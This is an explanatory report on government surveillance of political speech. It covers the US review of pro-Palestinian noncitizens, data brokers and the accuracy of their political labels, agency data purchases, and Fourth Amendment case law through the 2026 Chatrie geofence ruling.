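The government denied that such a policy existed. NewsNation's *Judge finds Trump policy targeting pro-Palestinian campus activists unlawful* reports that Justice Department lawyer William Kanellis called it a product of the plaintiffs' "imagination and creative conjuring" at the trial. Hatch testified that the analysts used their normal methods and looked for violence, obstruction and support for terrorism. Rubio argued that a 1952 immigration law allows the deportation of noncitizens whose presence could seriously harm foreign policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge finds Trump officials unlawfully targeted noncitizens for deportation over Gaza protests*. Officials also said the issue was who may be a guest in the country, not free speech.

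The Massachusetts court rejected this account in September 2025. It found that officials had deliberately singled out pro-Palestinian speech and ruled that this violated the First Amendment. A later order restricted the deportation of noncitizen students and faculty for such advocacy, according to *Federal Court Restricts Trump Administration's Ability to Deport Noncitizens for Pro-Palestinian Advocacy*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which helped bring the case.

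The facts about the review are unusually well established because the government did not dispute the Massachusetts court's findings of fact in the California case. In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that two provisions of immigration law were unconstitutional when officials used them to punish protected speech. The court also noted that officials had repeatedly acknowledged that none of the reports on the students relied on acts of violence or material support for terrorists.

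There is much less evidence about the use of AI. The Axios report relied on unnamed officials who described a plan. The professors' complaint alleged that the programme used AI to flag speech critical of Israel, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *AAUP v. Rubio* (2025). In the *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), published by the digital rights group EFF, three labour unions allege more broadly that the government uses AI and other automated tools to watch the online speech of noncitizens lawfully in the country for views it dislikes. In May 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether the unions had the right to sue, according to Law360's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America* (2026), so the court had not yet tested the unions' claims.

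It is reasonable to think that officials used some automated review of posts, because they said they would, but the evidence suggests that software didn't pick out the best-known targets. The report on Mahmoud Khalil, a Columbia University protester, drew on news articles, social media posts and a Canary Mission page describing Khalil as a lead negotiator for a student group. Khalil had expressed political views so publicly that investigators didn't need to infer them.

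### Missing error rates

Operators of these systems almost never publish error rates. The Xinjiang bulletin gives the number of detentions but no error rate, and neither the reports on the Hefei device nor the Axios report on AI-assisted visa reviews includes accuracy figures. By contrast, outsiders scored the protest forecaster EMBERS, and its developers published the results.

EMBERS's protest forecasts were easier to score because a protest either happens or doesn't. To measure the error rate for hidden disloyalty, a government would need to find out what a sample of people really thought, including some whom the system had cleared, without frightening them into lying. Some mistakes are much easier to count, such as a flag on the wrong person, a dead person's identity card or a post that an official misread. An agency could check a random sample of its own flags for these errors. This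 would give only a minimum error rate, since a flag can have all the facts right and still be wrong about the person's loyalty.

### Chilling effects

Screening can also have a chilling effect on people it never flags, who give up lawful speech or activity because they fear the consequences. The evidence from Xinjiang comes mainly from interviews with people who had left the region. Many of them told Human Rights Watch that they avoided saying anything of substance to relatives or neighbours, or on social media. One man said people didn't know which apps or web pages counted as unlawful. Another set off an alarm when he entered a shopping centre a week after leaving police detention. Officers advised him to stay away from public places, and after he set off a second alarm, at a checkpoint, he stayed at home for weeks.

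These accounts are consistent with one another, but people who left Xinjiang may have been more frightened or worse treated than those who remain. Those who left also lived through mass detention, so their silence can't be attributed to the software alone.

Witnesses at the US trial testified that students and academics had censored themselves, according to Duke Law. The professors' associations alleged that noncitizen academics took down posts, stopped teaching some material and avoided travel and conferences, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression. The plaintiffs' lawyers chose witnesses who could show harm, so the testimony is good evidence that some people fell silent but can't show what share did. The court found that officials meant to chill speech, but that finding doesn't establish how large the effect was.

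Very few arrests may have been enough to deter people from writing. AAUP's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Findings of Fact and Requested Rulings of Law* (2025) focuses on five targeted noncitizens and says that the government arrested and detained four of them. The arrests were highly publicised, and the president and cabinet members promised more. Someone deciding whether to write an article could not have known that analysts had written reports on fewer than 250 people, and might have greatly overestimated the risk.

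False alarms could strengthen or weaken this fear. In the base-rate example, a dissident has an 85% chance of being flagged and anyone else has a 15% chance, so a dissident who learned to behave like everyone else would be much safer. If police arrest people at random to fill quotas, obeying doesn't make anyone safer, and people have less reason to conform. On this argument, a state that wants obedience should care about accuracy.

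The interviews suggest why inaccurate screening can still intimidate people. People in Xinjiang could see that some behaviour led to trouble but didn't know which, so they gave up many harmless things to be safe. A vague rule can therefore silence more people than a clear one.

A better study would measure speech before and after a policy begins, in a group that the policy threatens and a similar group that it doesn't. It could reasonably compare the posts, publications and course lists of noncitizen and citizen academics in the same departments, before and after March 2025. If citizens also became more cautious, the comparison would understate the effect. List experiments could also estimate how many people in each group were avoiding a subject.

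## Data brokers and their government customers

Most researchers who tested political inference got their data from volunteers, companies or public websites. US agencies can buy similar records. Whether those records reveal anyone's politics depends on how they reach the market and how accurate their labels are.

### From an app or a shop to a buyer

Online advertising supplies much of the location data for sale. Suppose a woman installs a free weather app and lets it use her location.

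1. The app contains software from advertising companies, which can collect the phone's position and its advertising identifier.
2. When the app has room for an advert, it sends a message called a bid request to an advertising exchange. The message describes the phone and the app, and it may include the identifier and the position.
3. The exchange passes the request to many possible advertisers, who have a fraction of a second to bid. The winner shows her an advert, but the losers have received the same information.
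4. A broker gathers bid requests, either by joining the auctions or by buying from a company that does, and pools them with data from other apps. All the records with her identifier form a history of where her phone has been.
5. The broker may link the identifier to a home address, an email address or a name. It then sells raw records, lists of phones whose owners supposedly share a trait, or a tool for searching the data.

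Shop purchases usually reach brokers by a different route. A loyalty card ties each purchase to the name, phone number or email address the customer signed up with, and a broker can use the same details to match the purchases to other records. ODNI (2022), a report by outside advisers to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, quotes two official accounts of this trade. Congress's auditors found in 2013 that data resellers drew on public records, loyalty cards, warranty registrations, contests and web browsing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) added in 2014 that each source may supply only a few facts about a person, but brokers combine them into a detailed picture.

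Data brokers can link data to the wrong person. A couple may share one loyalty card, a phone number may have passed to a new owner, and location data may suggest that a night nurse lives at the hospital. Such mistakes would attribute one person's politics to another, even if the political model were accurate.

Brokers advertise the size of their collections. The advisers cite LexisNexis, which offered more than 84 billion records from over 10,000 sources, and Exactis, which offered more than 3.5 billion. These figures don't measure how many of the records are correct or up to date.

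Removing names doesn't make the records anonymous. The advisers cite a December 2019 New York Times investigation. The journalists had 50 billion location records from more than 12 million phones, and they tracked President Trump's movements through the phone of a member of the Secret Service detail.

People seldom know where their data ends up. In a January 2024 letter to the Director of National Intelligence, Senator Ron Wyden wrote that app developers and advertising companies had not meaningfully told users that their data was being sold. Several brokers had refused to tell Congress where they got their data and which agencies bought it.

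### Political labels for sale

The voter file is the most directly political product that data brokers sell. States keep lists of registered voters, which usually show each voter's name and address and which past elections they voted in, but never whom they voted for. Companies such as L2 and TargetSmart merge the state lists into a national file and add phone numbers and consumer data.

In the states that record party registration, a company can copy a voter's party from the voter file. For everyone else, it has to infer the party. It typically surveys a sample of voters, trains a model on their answers and uses the model to score each person in the file on how likely they are to support a party. If the scores are well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 people who score 80 for the Democrats will be Democrats. A campaign does little harm by knocking on the other 20 doors, but an investigator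 who treats all 100 people as Democrats will be wrong about roughly 20 identifiable individuals.

The other main product is the audience segment, a list of phones or browsers whose owners, according to the broker, share a trait such as being male, liking sport or leaning conservative. Brokers build some political segments from location data. In a December 2024 case, the FTC alleged that the broker Gravy Analytics had used such data to infer people's political activities and religious views and had sold the results.

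### How accurate the labels are

*Commercial Voter Files and the Study of U.S. Politics* (Pew Research Center, 2018) tested five commercial files on members of Pew's own survey panel, who had already told Pew which party they supported. Each file contained between 50% and 79% of the panel members, and 91% appeared in at least one. On average, a file's party label matched the person's own answer for about two-thirds of the members it contained.

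The files' two-thirds accuracy is not much better than the 63.9% that Kim and Zilinsky got when predicting presidential votes from five demographic facts, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable. One might expect a larger advantage, since many of the files could copy a person's party from official records. Those records can be misleading, because some people registered with a party decades ago and have voted against it ever since.

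People missing from the files lower the figure further. If a file contains 70% of adults and gives the correct party for two-thirds of them, it is correct for only about 47% of all adults. The people missing from Pew's files tended to be younger, move house more often and take less interest in politics. People who have given up on official politics altogether are therefore among those a voter file is least likely to describe correctly.

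Consumer data may add little to public records. In *Hacking the Electorate* (2015), the political scientist Eitan Hersh argued that American campaigns get most of their useful information about voters from public records such as registration lists. Campaigns therefore know much more about voters in states that publish more. Hersh's argument predates Conway and Boxell's large card-payment model, which distinguished donors to opposing causes well. However, voter file companies don't generally have years of payment records for each voter.

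*How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) reports three field tests of more than 90 audience segments from 19 brokers, comparing the people in them with people chosen at random. Buying a segment raised the chance of reaching someone with the desired trait by between 0% and 77% on average, depending on the test. If 20% of internet users had the trait, a 77% improvement would mean that about 35% of the people in the segment had it and the other 65% were mislabelled.

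Some segments did worse than chance. Users whom brokers had labelled male were men only about 42% of the time on average. The German studies found that gender is among the easiest traits to predict from browsing, so the error probably came from the brokers' methods or how they matched records to devices, rather than from a lack of information.

In *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (2024), Neumann, Tucker and colleagues ran five field tests with 15 brokers and found that richer people were more likely to have a broker profile and to have an accurate one. An agency that relied on these profiles would make more mistakes about poorer people.

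The audits covered demographic traits and interests, so they are only indirect evidence of how accurate political segments are. Party could be easier to label than an interest in sport, because brokers can copy it from registration records, or harder than gender, because browsing reveals less about it. Buyers have little means of checking a segment's accuracy. A campaign may notice that a segment responds badly to its adverts, but an agency that buys a list of supposed radicals gets no such feedback.

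Agencies can also buy the underlying data on purchases and movements and train their own models instead of relying on brokers' ready-made labels. Those models would have the same limits as the researchers' models, and there would be the same shortage of reliable examples of people's true loyalties to train them on.

### What agencies buy

The intelligence agencies call the data they buy "commercially available information". Advisers to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) finished a report on it in January 2022, which the government declassified in June 2023. The following examples come from the contracts and programmes listed in the report, some of which were only under consideration.

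| Agency | Data or service | Purpose, where stated |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Social media alerts from ZeroFox | |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Social media reports on individuals | Checking people who seek a security clearance |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Phone locations from around the world | |
| Homeland Security's intelligence office | CLEAR, a Thomson Reuters database of public and commercial records | Working out who someone is |
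| Homeland Security's intelligence office | Web of Science, a database of academic papers | Finding foreign researchers with links to their country's military |
| US Navy | Sayari's database of companies and people | Tracing networks under US sanctions |
| Coast Guard | Babel Street's software | Collecting and translating public posts |

None of these entries mentions party or political leaning, and the disclosed purchases are mostly for identifying people, tracing companies and following events. This is weak evidence about what the agencies do, because parts of the report are still secret.

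The phone location programme has the clearest connection to protests. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) told Congress in January 2021 that it paid another agency to buy location data collected from smartphones. The seller didn't separate American locations from foreign ones, so the DIA did, keeping the American records in a separate database. Staff needed approval from lawyers, an oversight office and senior leaders to search that database. They had received permission only five times in two and a half years, although one search could cover many phones.

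The advisers warned that bought data could be used to identify every person at a protest or rally, according to Biometric Update's *FBI, DIA pressed on purchases of Americans’ phone location data*. CBS News describes a similar warning about religious activities. Brokers' data has gaps, so "every person" is an overstatement, but an agency wouldn't need complete data to find several hundred people it could question.

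Other agencies buy different kinds of records. According to Wyden's letter, the National Security Agency was buying Americans' domestic internet metadata, which describes connections but not the content of messages. Metadata can show which websites a person's device contacts, which could reveal more about their politics than a shopping record. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, lists communications data and licence plate readings alongside location data in *How Law Enforcement and Intelligence Agencies Are Buying Your Data from Brokers* (2023). The Cato Institute's *The Federal Government Has a New Plan to Access Your Private Data* adds airline passengers' flight records.

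#### The FBI's statement in March 2026

In March 2023 Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, told senators that the bureau had once bought location data derived from internet advertising for a national security pilot project, but that to his knowledge it no longer did so.

Three years later, at a Senate hearing on 18 March 2026, Wyden got a different answer when he asked Kash Patel, by then the director, to commit to not buying Americans' location data. Patel did not commit. He testified, "We do purchase commercially available information that is consistent with the Constitution", and said it had "led to some valuable intelligence". Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026) reproduces the exchange and treats it as an admission that the FBI buys location data.

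That reading is reasonable because the question was about location, but Patel's words cover every kind of commercial data. Techdirt also portrays the FBI as having bought location data continuously since before 2023, which conflicts with Wray's description of a project that had ended. The testimony establishes that the FBI buys data and finds it useful, but not how much it buys, about whom, or whether any of it concerns political activity.

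#### Border and immigration agencies

The border agencies' purchases are better documented because outsiders have obtained internal records. In 2022 the American Civil Liberties Union published thousands of pages it had obtained by suing the Department of Homeland Security. The records included about 113,654 location points from the south-western United States for one three-day period in 2018, or more than 26 a minute. The broker Venntel, a subsidiary of Gravy Analytics, supplied the points, which came from phone apps.

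The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2023 that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Secret Service had bought phone location data without following the department's privacy policies. One CBP employee had used the data to track co-workers. This was a single case, but it shows that, however accurate a model is, someone with access to a search tool can look up a person they already know of, such as a colleague, a former partner or a political opponent.

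CBP has also used data from the online advertising system to track people's movements, according to reporting by the news site 404 Media that the Cato Institute cites. Ad auctions are attractive because they send out a new record whenever an app has space to sell, so a buyer doesn't have to persuade each app's developer to hand over data.

In July 2026 404 Media published a leaked list of the tools available to ICE officials. Cushing, in *locate x*, a collection of Techdirt posts named after a phone-tracking product, summarises it. The tools included:

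- location data from smartphones, and a national database of licence plate readings collected by Vigilant Solutions and its partners
- a database of insurance claims on property and vehicles
- facial recognition from Clearview, with access given "under specific circumstances"
- software for monitoring social media and for staying anonymous online
- the FTC's database of consumer complaints

The document seems to date from 2024. It leaves out ICE's newer mobile tools, and the agency may have dropped some of those it lists. It also doesn't show how often officials use the tools, or for what. The variety of data still matters for political inference. Social media posts contain the opinions that location and insurance records lack, so officials don't have to predict politics from purchases, and the other records help them find the person who wrote the posts.

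### Why agencies buy

Government agencies buy data partly because it can reduce the cost and risk of getting the same information secretly, according to ODNI's advisers. Agencies also say that foreign governments can buy the data, and that American intelligence would be at a serious disadvantage without them. The advisers accept that the data are valuable, but foreign governments' ability to buy them is also a reason to restrict sales. The advisers cite a Duke University study in which three of ten large brokers advertised that they could identify US military personnel. Limits on sellers would reduce the risks from both American and foreign government purchases, whereas a ban on American agencies alone would not stop foreign purchases.

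A second reason, according to Homeland Security's intelligence office, is that commercial databases reduce mistakes. Its staff compare names and addresses in CLEAR with the department's own records to avoid confusing one person with another. This is plausible for facts such as an address, which an official can check against other sources. It has little bearing on inferred traits such as party, for which the databases have no better evidence than a model's prediction.

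The advisers also describe uses that don't involve profiling anyone. The National Security Agency used commercial records alongside its own intercepts to trace computers involved in cyberattacks, and one pattern in the data led it to 49 more internet addresses. Analysts use bulk movement data to study how people flee natural disasters. Other uses include preparing cover for spies, training AI models, and confirming that a surveillance target is abroad, which the law may require.

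The agencies' only unclassified examples of the data's value involved cyberattacks and disasters, and the advisers urged the agencies to publish more. Neither example required data on Americans' shopping habits or attendance at rallies. The public case for buying data is therefore strongest for data that have the least to do with politics.

Demand seems to be growing. In a memorandum, the U.S. Space Force (2026) calls commercial information a "fundamentally essential" source for intelligence but warns that it can expose information about Americans. In *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, Faiza Patel (2026) argues that access to commercial language models gives the Pentagon a powerful surveillance tool that could be used on Americans. Such models could read and connect records that analysts once had to go through by hand. The five searches of the Defense Intelligence Agency's American database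 suggest that approval rules, rather than analysts' time, limited its use. Elsewhere, faster analysis could make it worthwhile to buy data that nobody would have had time to use.

Critics believe that agencies buy data mainly to avoid asking a judge for a warrant. *Joint Comment Regarding OMB's Request for Information*, by the privacy group EPIC and others, argues that purchases let agencies evade the Fourth Amendment and privacy statutes. An agency may also buy a database because it is cheap and useful, and it is cheap partly because the agency doesn't have to apply for a warrant.

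### Why intelligence agencies report and police agencies do not

In 2022 the intelligence agencies had no full account of the data they bought. The advisers wrote that earlier attempts to compile one from past contracts had failed, and their first recommendation was that the 18 intelligence agencies and offices catalogue what they buy. When the report came out, Senator Ron Wyden's office said that the director's office didn't know which of its agencies were buying Americans' data.

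Public reporting grew out of Wyden's questions. At her confirmation hearing in 2021, Avril Haines promised to look into commercial data. She then appointed the advisers and, in May 2024, approved a common framework for the agencies. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* later made this standing policy. Each agency must describe its purchases of sensitive data to the director's office every year, including the source, purpose and volume, and the office must publish a report every two years.

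The government declassified the first of these reports on 15 September 2026, according to the intelligence agencies' page *Commercially Available Information*. Sherman (2026), who studies data brokers, describes the report in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* as short but says it contains new statistics on how much sensitive data the agencies buy, as well as some of their spending and some of the ways they use the data. Sherman argues that the report widened the transparency gap between the intelligence agencies and the rest of the government, and wants Congress to make federal law enforcement disclose its purchases too.

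The gap exists because the director's authority covers only the intelligence agencies. The policy applies to the intelligence branches of the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration, Homeland Security's intelligence office and the Coast Guard's intelligence staff, but not to ICE or CBP. The FBI also buys data for ordinary criminal investigations, and the policy doesn't cover those purchases. If a purchase serves both intelligence and criminal investigations, the policy applies only as far as is practicable.

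No comparable official oversees data purchases across all of federal law enforcement. The White House budget office, which has some authority over every executive agency, asked the public how agencies should handle commercial data, and EPIC's comment responded to that request. The request didn't require agencies to report their purchases. An attorney general or a homeland security secretary could order their own department to publish figures, but the intelligence agencies published theirs only after a senator had pressed the issue for years.

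Even a complete set of intelligence reports would omit some information. The reporting duty covers data that the policy defines as sensitive, including political opinions and records that reveal how people exercise their right to assemble. Bulk phone locations from a rally should therefore count. But the definition excludes public records, even when an agency gets them through a paid subscription, and small samples that an agency examines before deciding whether to buy. A state's list of registered voters might therefore not count as sensitive, even though it may give each voter's party. A company's modelled party score would be harder to describe as a public record. Agencies can also withhold details to protect their sources and methods.

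### Limits on the sellers

The FTC has acted against location brokers under its general power to stop unfair and deceptive business practices. In January 2024 it announced a settlement with the broker X-Mode, by then renamed Outlogic. The settlement barred the company from selling data about sensitive places and required it to set up procedures to stop customers from linking its data to political demonstrations or using the data to identify particular people.

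The FTC brought two more cases in December 2024, one of them against Mobilewalla. It alleged that between January 2018 and June 2020 the company collected more than 500 million advertising identifiers paired with precise locations, much of it from advertising auctions, including ones it had not won. The agency had never before called it unfair to collect auction data for purposes other than bidding. The complaint also covered Mobilewalla's 2020 profile of racial justice protesters. The settlement barred the company from collecting data in auctions for any purpose except bidding.

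The other case was against Gravy Analytics and Venntel, whose data had reached border agents. Their settlement restricts the sale of data about places such as clinics, churches and union offices, but it has limited exceptions for national security and law enforcement, so it protects people less from the government than from private buyers.

Each of these settlements binds only the companies named in it, so a rival can keep selling similar data until the FTC brings another case. Because the companies settled, no court decided whether the FTC's view of the law was right. Wyden nevertheless cited the X-Mode order in urging the intelligence agencies to buy only data that had met the FTC's standard for a lawful sale. If agencies adopted that rule, enforcement against sellers would also restrict government buyers.

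In April 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone companies, fined AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint almost $200 million in total for sharing customers' locations without their consent. The companies had sold access to intermediaries, which resold it, and a Missouri sheriff used one of the resulting services to locate people without legal authority. The carriers took the dispute to the Supreme Court, arguing that the commission couldn't fine them without a jury trial. Their argument had no bearing on brokers that collect locations through apps, which the commission doesn't regulate.

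California's Delete Act of 2023 created a system that lets residents tell every data broker registered in the state to delete their data with a single request. The system opened to the public in January 2026, and brokers have had to process requests since August. They must check for new requests at least every 45 days and keep deleting any data they later collect about the same person.

A deletion request doesn't apply to data that a company, such as a shop with a loyalty scheme, collected directly from its own customers, or to records that an agency has already bought. Public records, including voter registrations, are also exempt. Californians can therefore use the system to have registered brokers delete their purchase and location histories, but not their party registration, which is usually a better guide to their politics.

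## The third-party doctrine from Miller to Chatrie

Rules like California's bind the companies that sell data. When an agency demands data from a company, the main constitutional limit is the Fourth Amendment, which protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches. If the demand counts as a search, the police generally need a warrant, and a judge may issue one only if they show probable cause and describe specifically what they are looking for. If it doesn't count, they can usually get the records with a subpoena, which requires no probable cause.

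### What counts as a search

Until the 1960s, courts deciding whether police had conducted a search mostly asked whether officers had physically intruded on someone's property. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), FBI agents had recorded a gambler's calls with a device fixed to the outside of a public phone booth. The Supreme Court held that this was a search even though the agents never entered the booth, because a caller who shuts the door is entitled to assume that nobody else is listening.

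Justice John Marshall Harlan's concurrence supplied the test that courts still use. A search occurs when the government intrudes on privacy that a person actually expects, if society is prepared to accept that expectation as reasonable. The Court also held that the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect what a person knowingly exposes to the public.

### Bank records and dialled numbers

The third-party doctrine comes from two cases in the 1970s. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents investigating an illegal whiskey still had used subpoenas to get a suspect's cheques and deposit slips from two banks. The Court held that this wasn't a search, because the documents were the banks' business records and the suspect had voluntarily given the banks the information in them, which employees saw in their ordinary work. The Court reasoned that people who reveal their affairs to someone else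 take the risk that the other party will tell the government.

In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), a robbery victim in Baltimore had been getting threatening calls from the robber. The police asked the phone company, without a warrant, to record the numbers dialled from a suspect's home, and one of them was the victim's. The Court reasoned that callers know they are giving these numbers to the company, which needs them to connect calls and keeps records for billing. The device that recorded the numbers, unlike the one in *Katz*, didn't pick up conversations.

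Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that callers had no real choice, because many people couldn't do without a phone. He added that members of unpopular political organisations might have good reason to keep their contacts private.

Congress can still protect such records by statute, and after *Miller* it passed the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which generally makes federal agencies notify customers before getting their bank records, with many exceptions. But the reasoning of the two cases applied far beyond banks and phone companies. A card payment, a website visit and a Like on Facebook all pass through a company, so on a strict reading none of them had any Fourth Amendment protection.

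### Jones and the mosaic theory

*United States v. Jones* (2012) was an early sign that the justices might limit the doctrine. Police had used a GPS tracker to follow a Washington nightclub owner's car for 28 days. The appeals court's reasoning, known as the mosaic theory, was that a stranger might see any one of the owner's trips but nobody would see them all, and that the whole month revealed what no single trip could, such as whether a person went to church every week or associated with a political group.

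All nine justices agreed that the tracking was a search, but the majority reached that conclusion because officers had physically attached a device to the car. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, would have relied on how long the tracking lasted. In his view, short-term tracking on public roads was acceptable, but long-term tracking for most offences was not, and four weeks was surely too long.

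Justice Sotomayor agreed about long-term tracking, giving that view five votes, and was also concerned about short-term tracking. She suggested that the Court might have to reconsider the third-party doctrine, since people now reveal to companies which websites they visit and which books, groceries and medicines they buy.

### Carpenter's exception

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused for the first time to apply the doctrine to phone location records. Investigators of a string of shop robberies had obtained court orders, which required less than probable cause, for two phone companies' records of the cell towers that a suspect's phone had used. One company supplied 127 days of records, with an average of 101 locations a day.

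Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for a 5–4 majority that getting seven days or more of these records was a search. The majority relied on several features of the data:

- They were deeply revealing, since a phone follows its owner into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters.
- They were comprehensive, and covered everyone who carried a phone, not only suspects.
- They let the police look back in time, cheaply, at someone they hadn't suspected when the phone company made the record.
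- People couldn't avoid creating them, because a phone logs its location automatically and modern life is hard to manage without one.

The first three features distinguish tower records from a few cheques, and the last weakens the claim that phone users share those records voluntarily. Roberts called the decision narrow. It left *Miller* and *Smith* standing and didn't decide whether the police needed a warrant for less than a week of records, or for a list of every phone that had used a particular tower.

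The decision gave lower courts no formula for weighing these features. Burdette (2026) notes in *Post-Carpenter Confusion to Post-Chatrie Clarity* that court opinions had cited *Carpenter* more than two thousand times in less than a decade.

### Chatrie v. United States

#### The robbery and the warrant

On 20 May 2019 a man with a gun stole $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Cameras and witnesses showed that he had seemed to be talking on a phone as he approached, but the police couldn't identify him. In June they got a geofence warrant for Google's Location History records. It followed a procedure that Google had worked out with law enforcement:

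1. Google gave the police the locations, without names, of every user it had recorded within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. There were 19.
2. The police picked nine of them, and Google supplied those users' movements over two hours, inside and outside the circle.
3. The police picked three of the nine, and Google handed over their names and contact details.

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and headed towards a residential area straight afterwards. He pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal against the use of the location evidence, and was sentenced to 141 months, according to *SCOTUS Holds Execution of Geofence Warrant is a Search Under Fourth Amendment* (2026).

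The trial judge found that the warrant violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception, which lets courts use evidence that officers gathered while reasonably relying on a warrant. A panel of the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, then held that there had been no search because Chatrie had voluntarily exposed two hours of location data to Google. The full appeals court split 7–7 on whether there had been a search.

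#### Kagan's reasoning

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Chatrie* that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of the six, arguing that every reason for protecting cell-tower records applied at least as well to Google's Location History. Google's records placed a phone within about 20 metres, while those in *Carpenter* placed it within an area of between one-eighth of a square mile and four square miles. Google also took about 720 readings a day and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. The police could use such a database to look back at any place they chose, and Kagan gave a protest march as one example.

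Kagan added an argument that the Court hadn't needed in *Carpenter*. Few people know that cell-tower records exist, but Google's users consult and edit their Location History as a journal of where they have been. That makes it similar to emails, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even though a company stores them.

The government mainly argued that two hours of data was too little to count. Kagan replied that the Fourth Amendment has never depended on how much the police learn, and pointed out that the recordings in *Katz* lasted only 18 minutes. An exemption for a few hours of data would also be hard to administer. If the limit were six hours, it would be unclear whether an officer could request the morning's records and then make a second request for the afternoon's. An agency that can pick any two hours from a complete record also has, in effect, power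 over the whole record.

The government's second argument was the third-party doctrine. It said that, unlike carrying a phone, turning on Location History was a choice, and that only about a third of Google's account holders had made it. Kagan gave three answers:

- **The choice was poorly informed.** Google prompted people repeatedly and warned Android users that their devices wouldn't "work correctly" without the service. The prompt didn't tell them how often or how precisely Google would record their location, or that the government might get the records.
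- **Counting users doesn't produce a workable rule.** The government said the case would be much closer if 80% of account holders had turned the service on. Under that approach, people could lose their protection when an app became less popular.
- **Almost everything people do on a smartphone involves some kind of opt-in.** Sending an email or uploading a photo also requires a deliberate act that puts private material on a company's servers. People carry smartphones to use the apps on them, so someone who does the ordinary things phone users do has not given up the information to the government.

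The last answer could cover far more than location, but Kagan stated the holding in terms of location records. Most of the argument since then comes from this difference between the broad reasoning and the narrower holding.

#### Who joined what

Roberts, Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined Kagan's opinion in full. Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would also have ruled the second and third steps of the warrant invalid, because officers chose whom to look at more closely without going back to a judge. The officers first asked for further data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

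Neil Gorsuch supplied the sixth vote but rejected the majority's reasoning. He thinks the *Katz* test has no basis in the Constitution's text and that nobody knows whether it depends on the privacy people do expect or the privacy they should expect. He would instead ask whether the government had searched a person's papers or effects. In his view, the location records were Chatrie's property even though Google stored them, because Chatrie could edit, export and delete them and Google had promised to keep others out.

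Alito wrote the main dissent, but no other justice joined all of it. Clarence Thomas joined only the first part, where Alito argued that the Court shouldn't have decided the case because the conviction would almost certainly stand under the good-faith exception and Google had already changed its system. Amy Coney Barrett joined only the parts applying the older cases and *Carpenter*, where Alito reasoned that Chatrie had chosen to share the data, that two hours of data was much less than the records in *Carpenter*, and that the circle centred on a public place. In her own one-paragraph dissent, Barrett accepted *Carpenter* and the decision to hear the case.

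#### What the Court left open

The justices sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether each step of this warrant had probable cause and was specific enough, and whether the good-faith exception still applies. They did not rule that geofence warrants are unlawful, and they left room for warrantless searches in emergencies.

The ruling has little practical effect on Google, which since July 2025 has kept Location History on users' devices and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants. Other companies still hold location records. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) gives the example of Starbucks, whose privacy notice allows it to collect customers' precise location and sets no specific limit on how long it can keep the data.

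### Tower dumps and other rulings

The next test is the tower dump, a demand for records of every phone that connected to a given cell tower during a set period. Some courts had already restricted tower dumps before *Chatrie*. A New Jersey appeals court held in *State v. Bryant* that they are searches and require specific warrants, according to Roche's *New Jersey Appellate Court Sets Constitutional Limits on Tower Dump Warrants*. PhoneArena's *Cell tower blanket search violates the Constitution* reports that Miranda Du, a federal judge in Nevada, also called them searches in a 2025 case in which investigators had placed a suspect's phone near several crime scenes.

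On 5 August 2026 Judge Carlton Reeves, a federal judge in Mississippi, went further and held that no warrant for a tower dump can be constitutional. FBI agents investigating violent crimes around Jackson had been refused once, and then asked for 10 to 30 minutes of records at each of six locations, limited to phones that had connected to two or more of the towers.

Reeves denied the request, according to *Signal Lost* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Narrowing the results afterwards couldn't fix the problem, because the phone companies would still have to search everyone's records to find the overlaps. The agents also lacked probable cause for each phone in the dump. Reeves rejected a comparison with security cameras because cameras record people in public, while tower records can also identify people inside buildings.

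The ruling relied heavily on *United States v. Smith* (2024), a case unrelated to *Smith v. Maryland*. In it, the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind Mississippi's federal judges, decided against geofence warrants. The law differs elsewhere. The Eighth Circuit, for example, found probable cause for tower dumps in 2021. Reeves's decision binds no other court, and Yona (2026) reports in *Feds Swing for (Geo)Fences With Fifth Circuit Appeal for Tower Dump Data* that the government gave notice of an appeal on 3 September.

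These disputes matter for protests because a tower dump or geofence warrant can produce a list of the phones in a crowd. Going to a rally isn't a crime, so the police can't get a warrant just to learn who was there. But if someone smashes a window at the rally, whether the police can get the list depends on whose phones the probable cause must cover.

*Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) describes two possible standards for geofence warrants. A strict one would require probable cause to believe that everyone in the area had committed the crime, which would rule out nearly all such warrants. A looser one, which Kavanaugh suggested at the hearing, would treat everyone there as either a suspect or a witness. Under the looser standard, police investigating one broken window at a march could obtain location data on the whole crowd.

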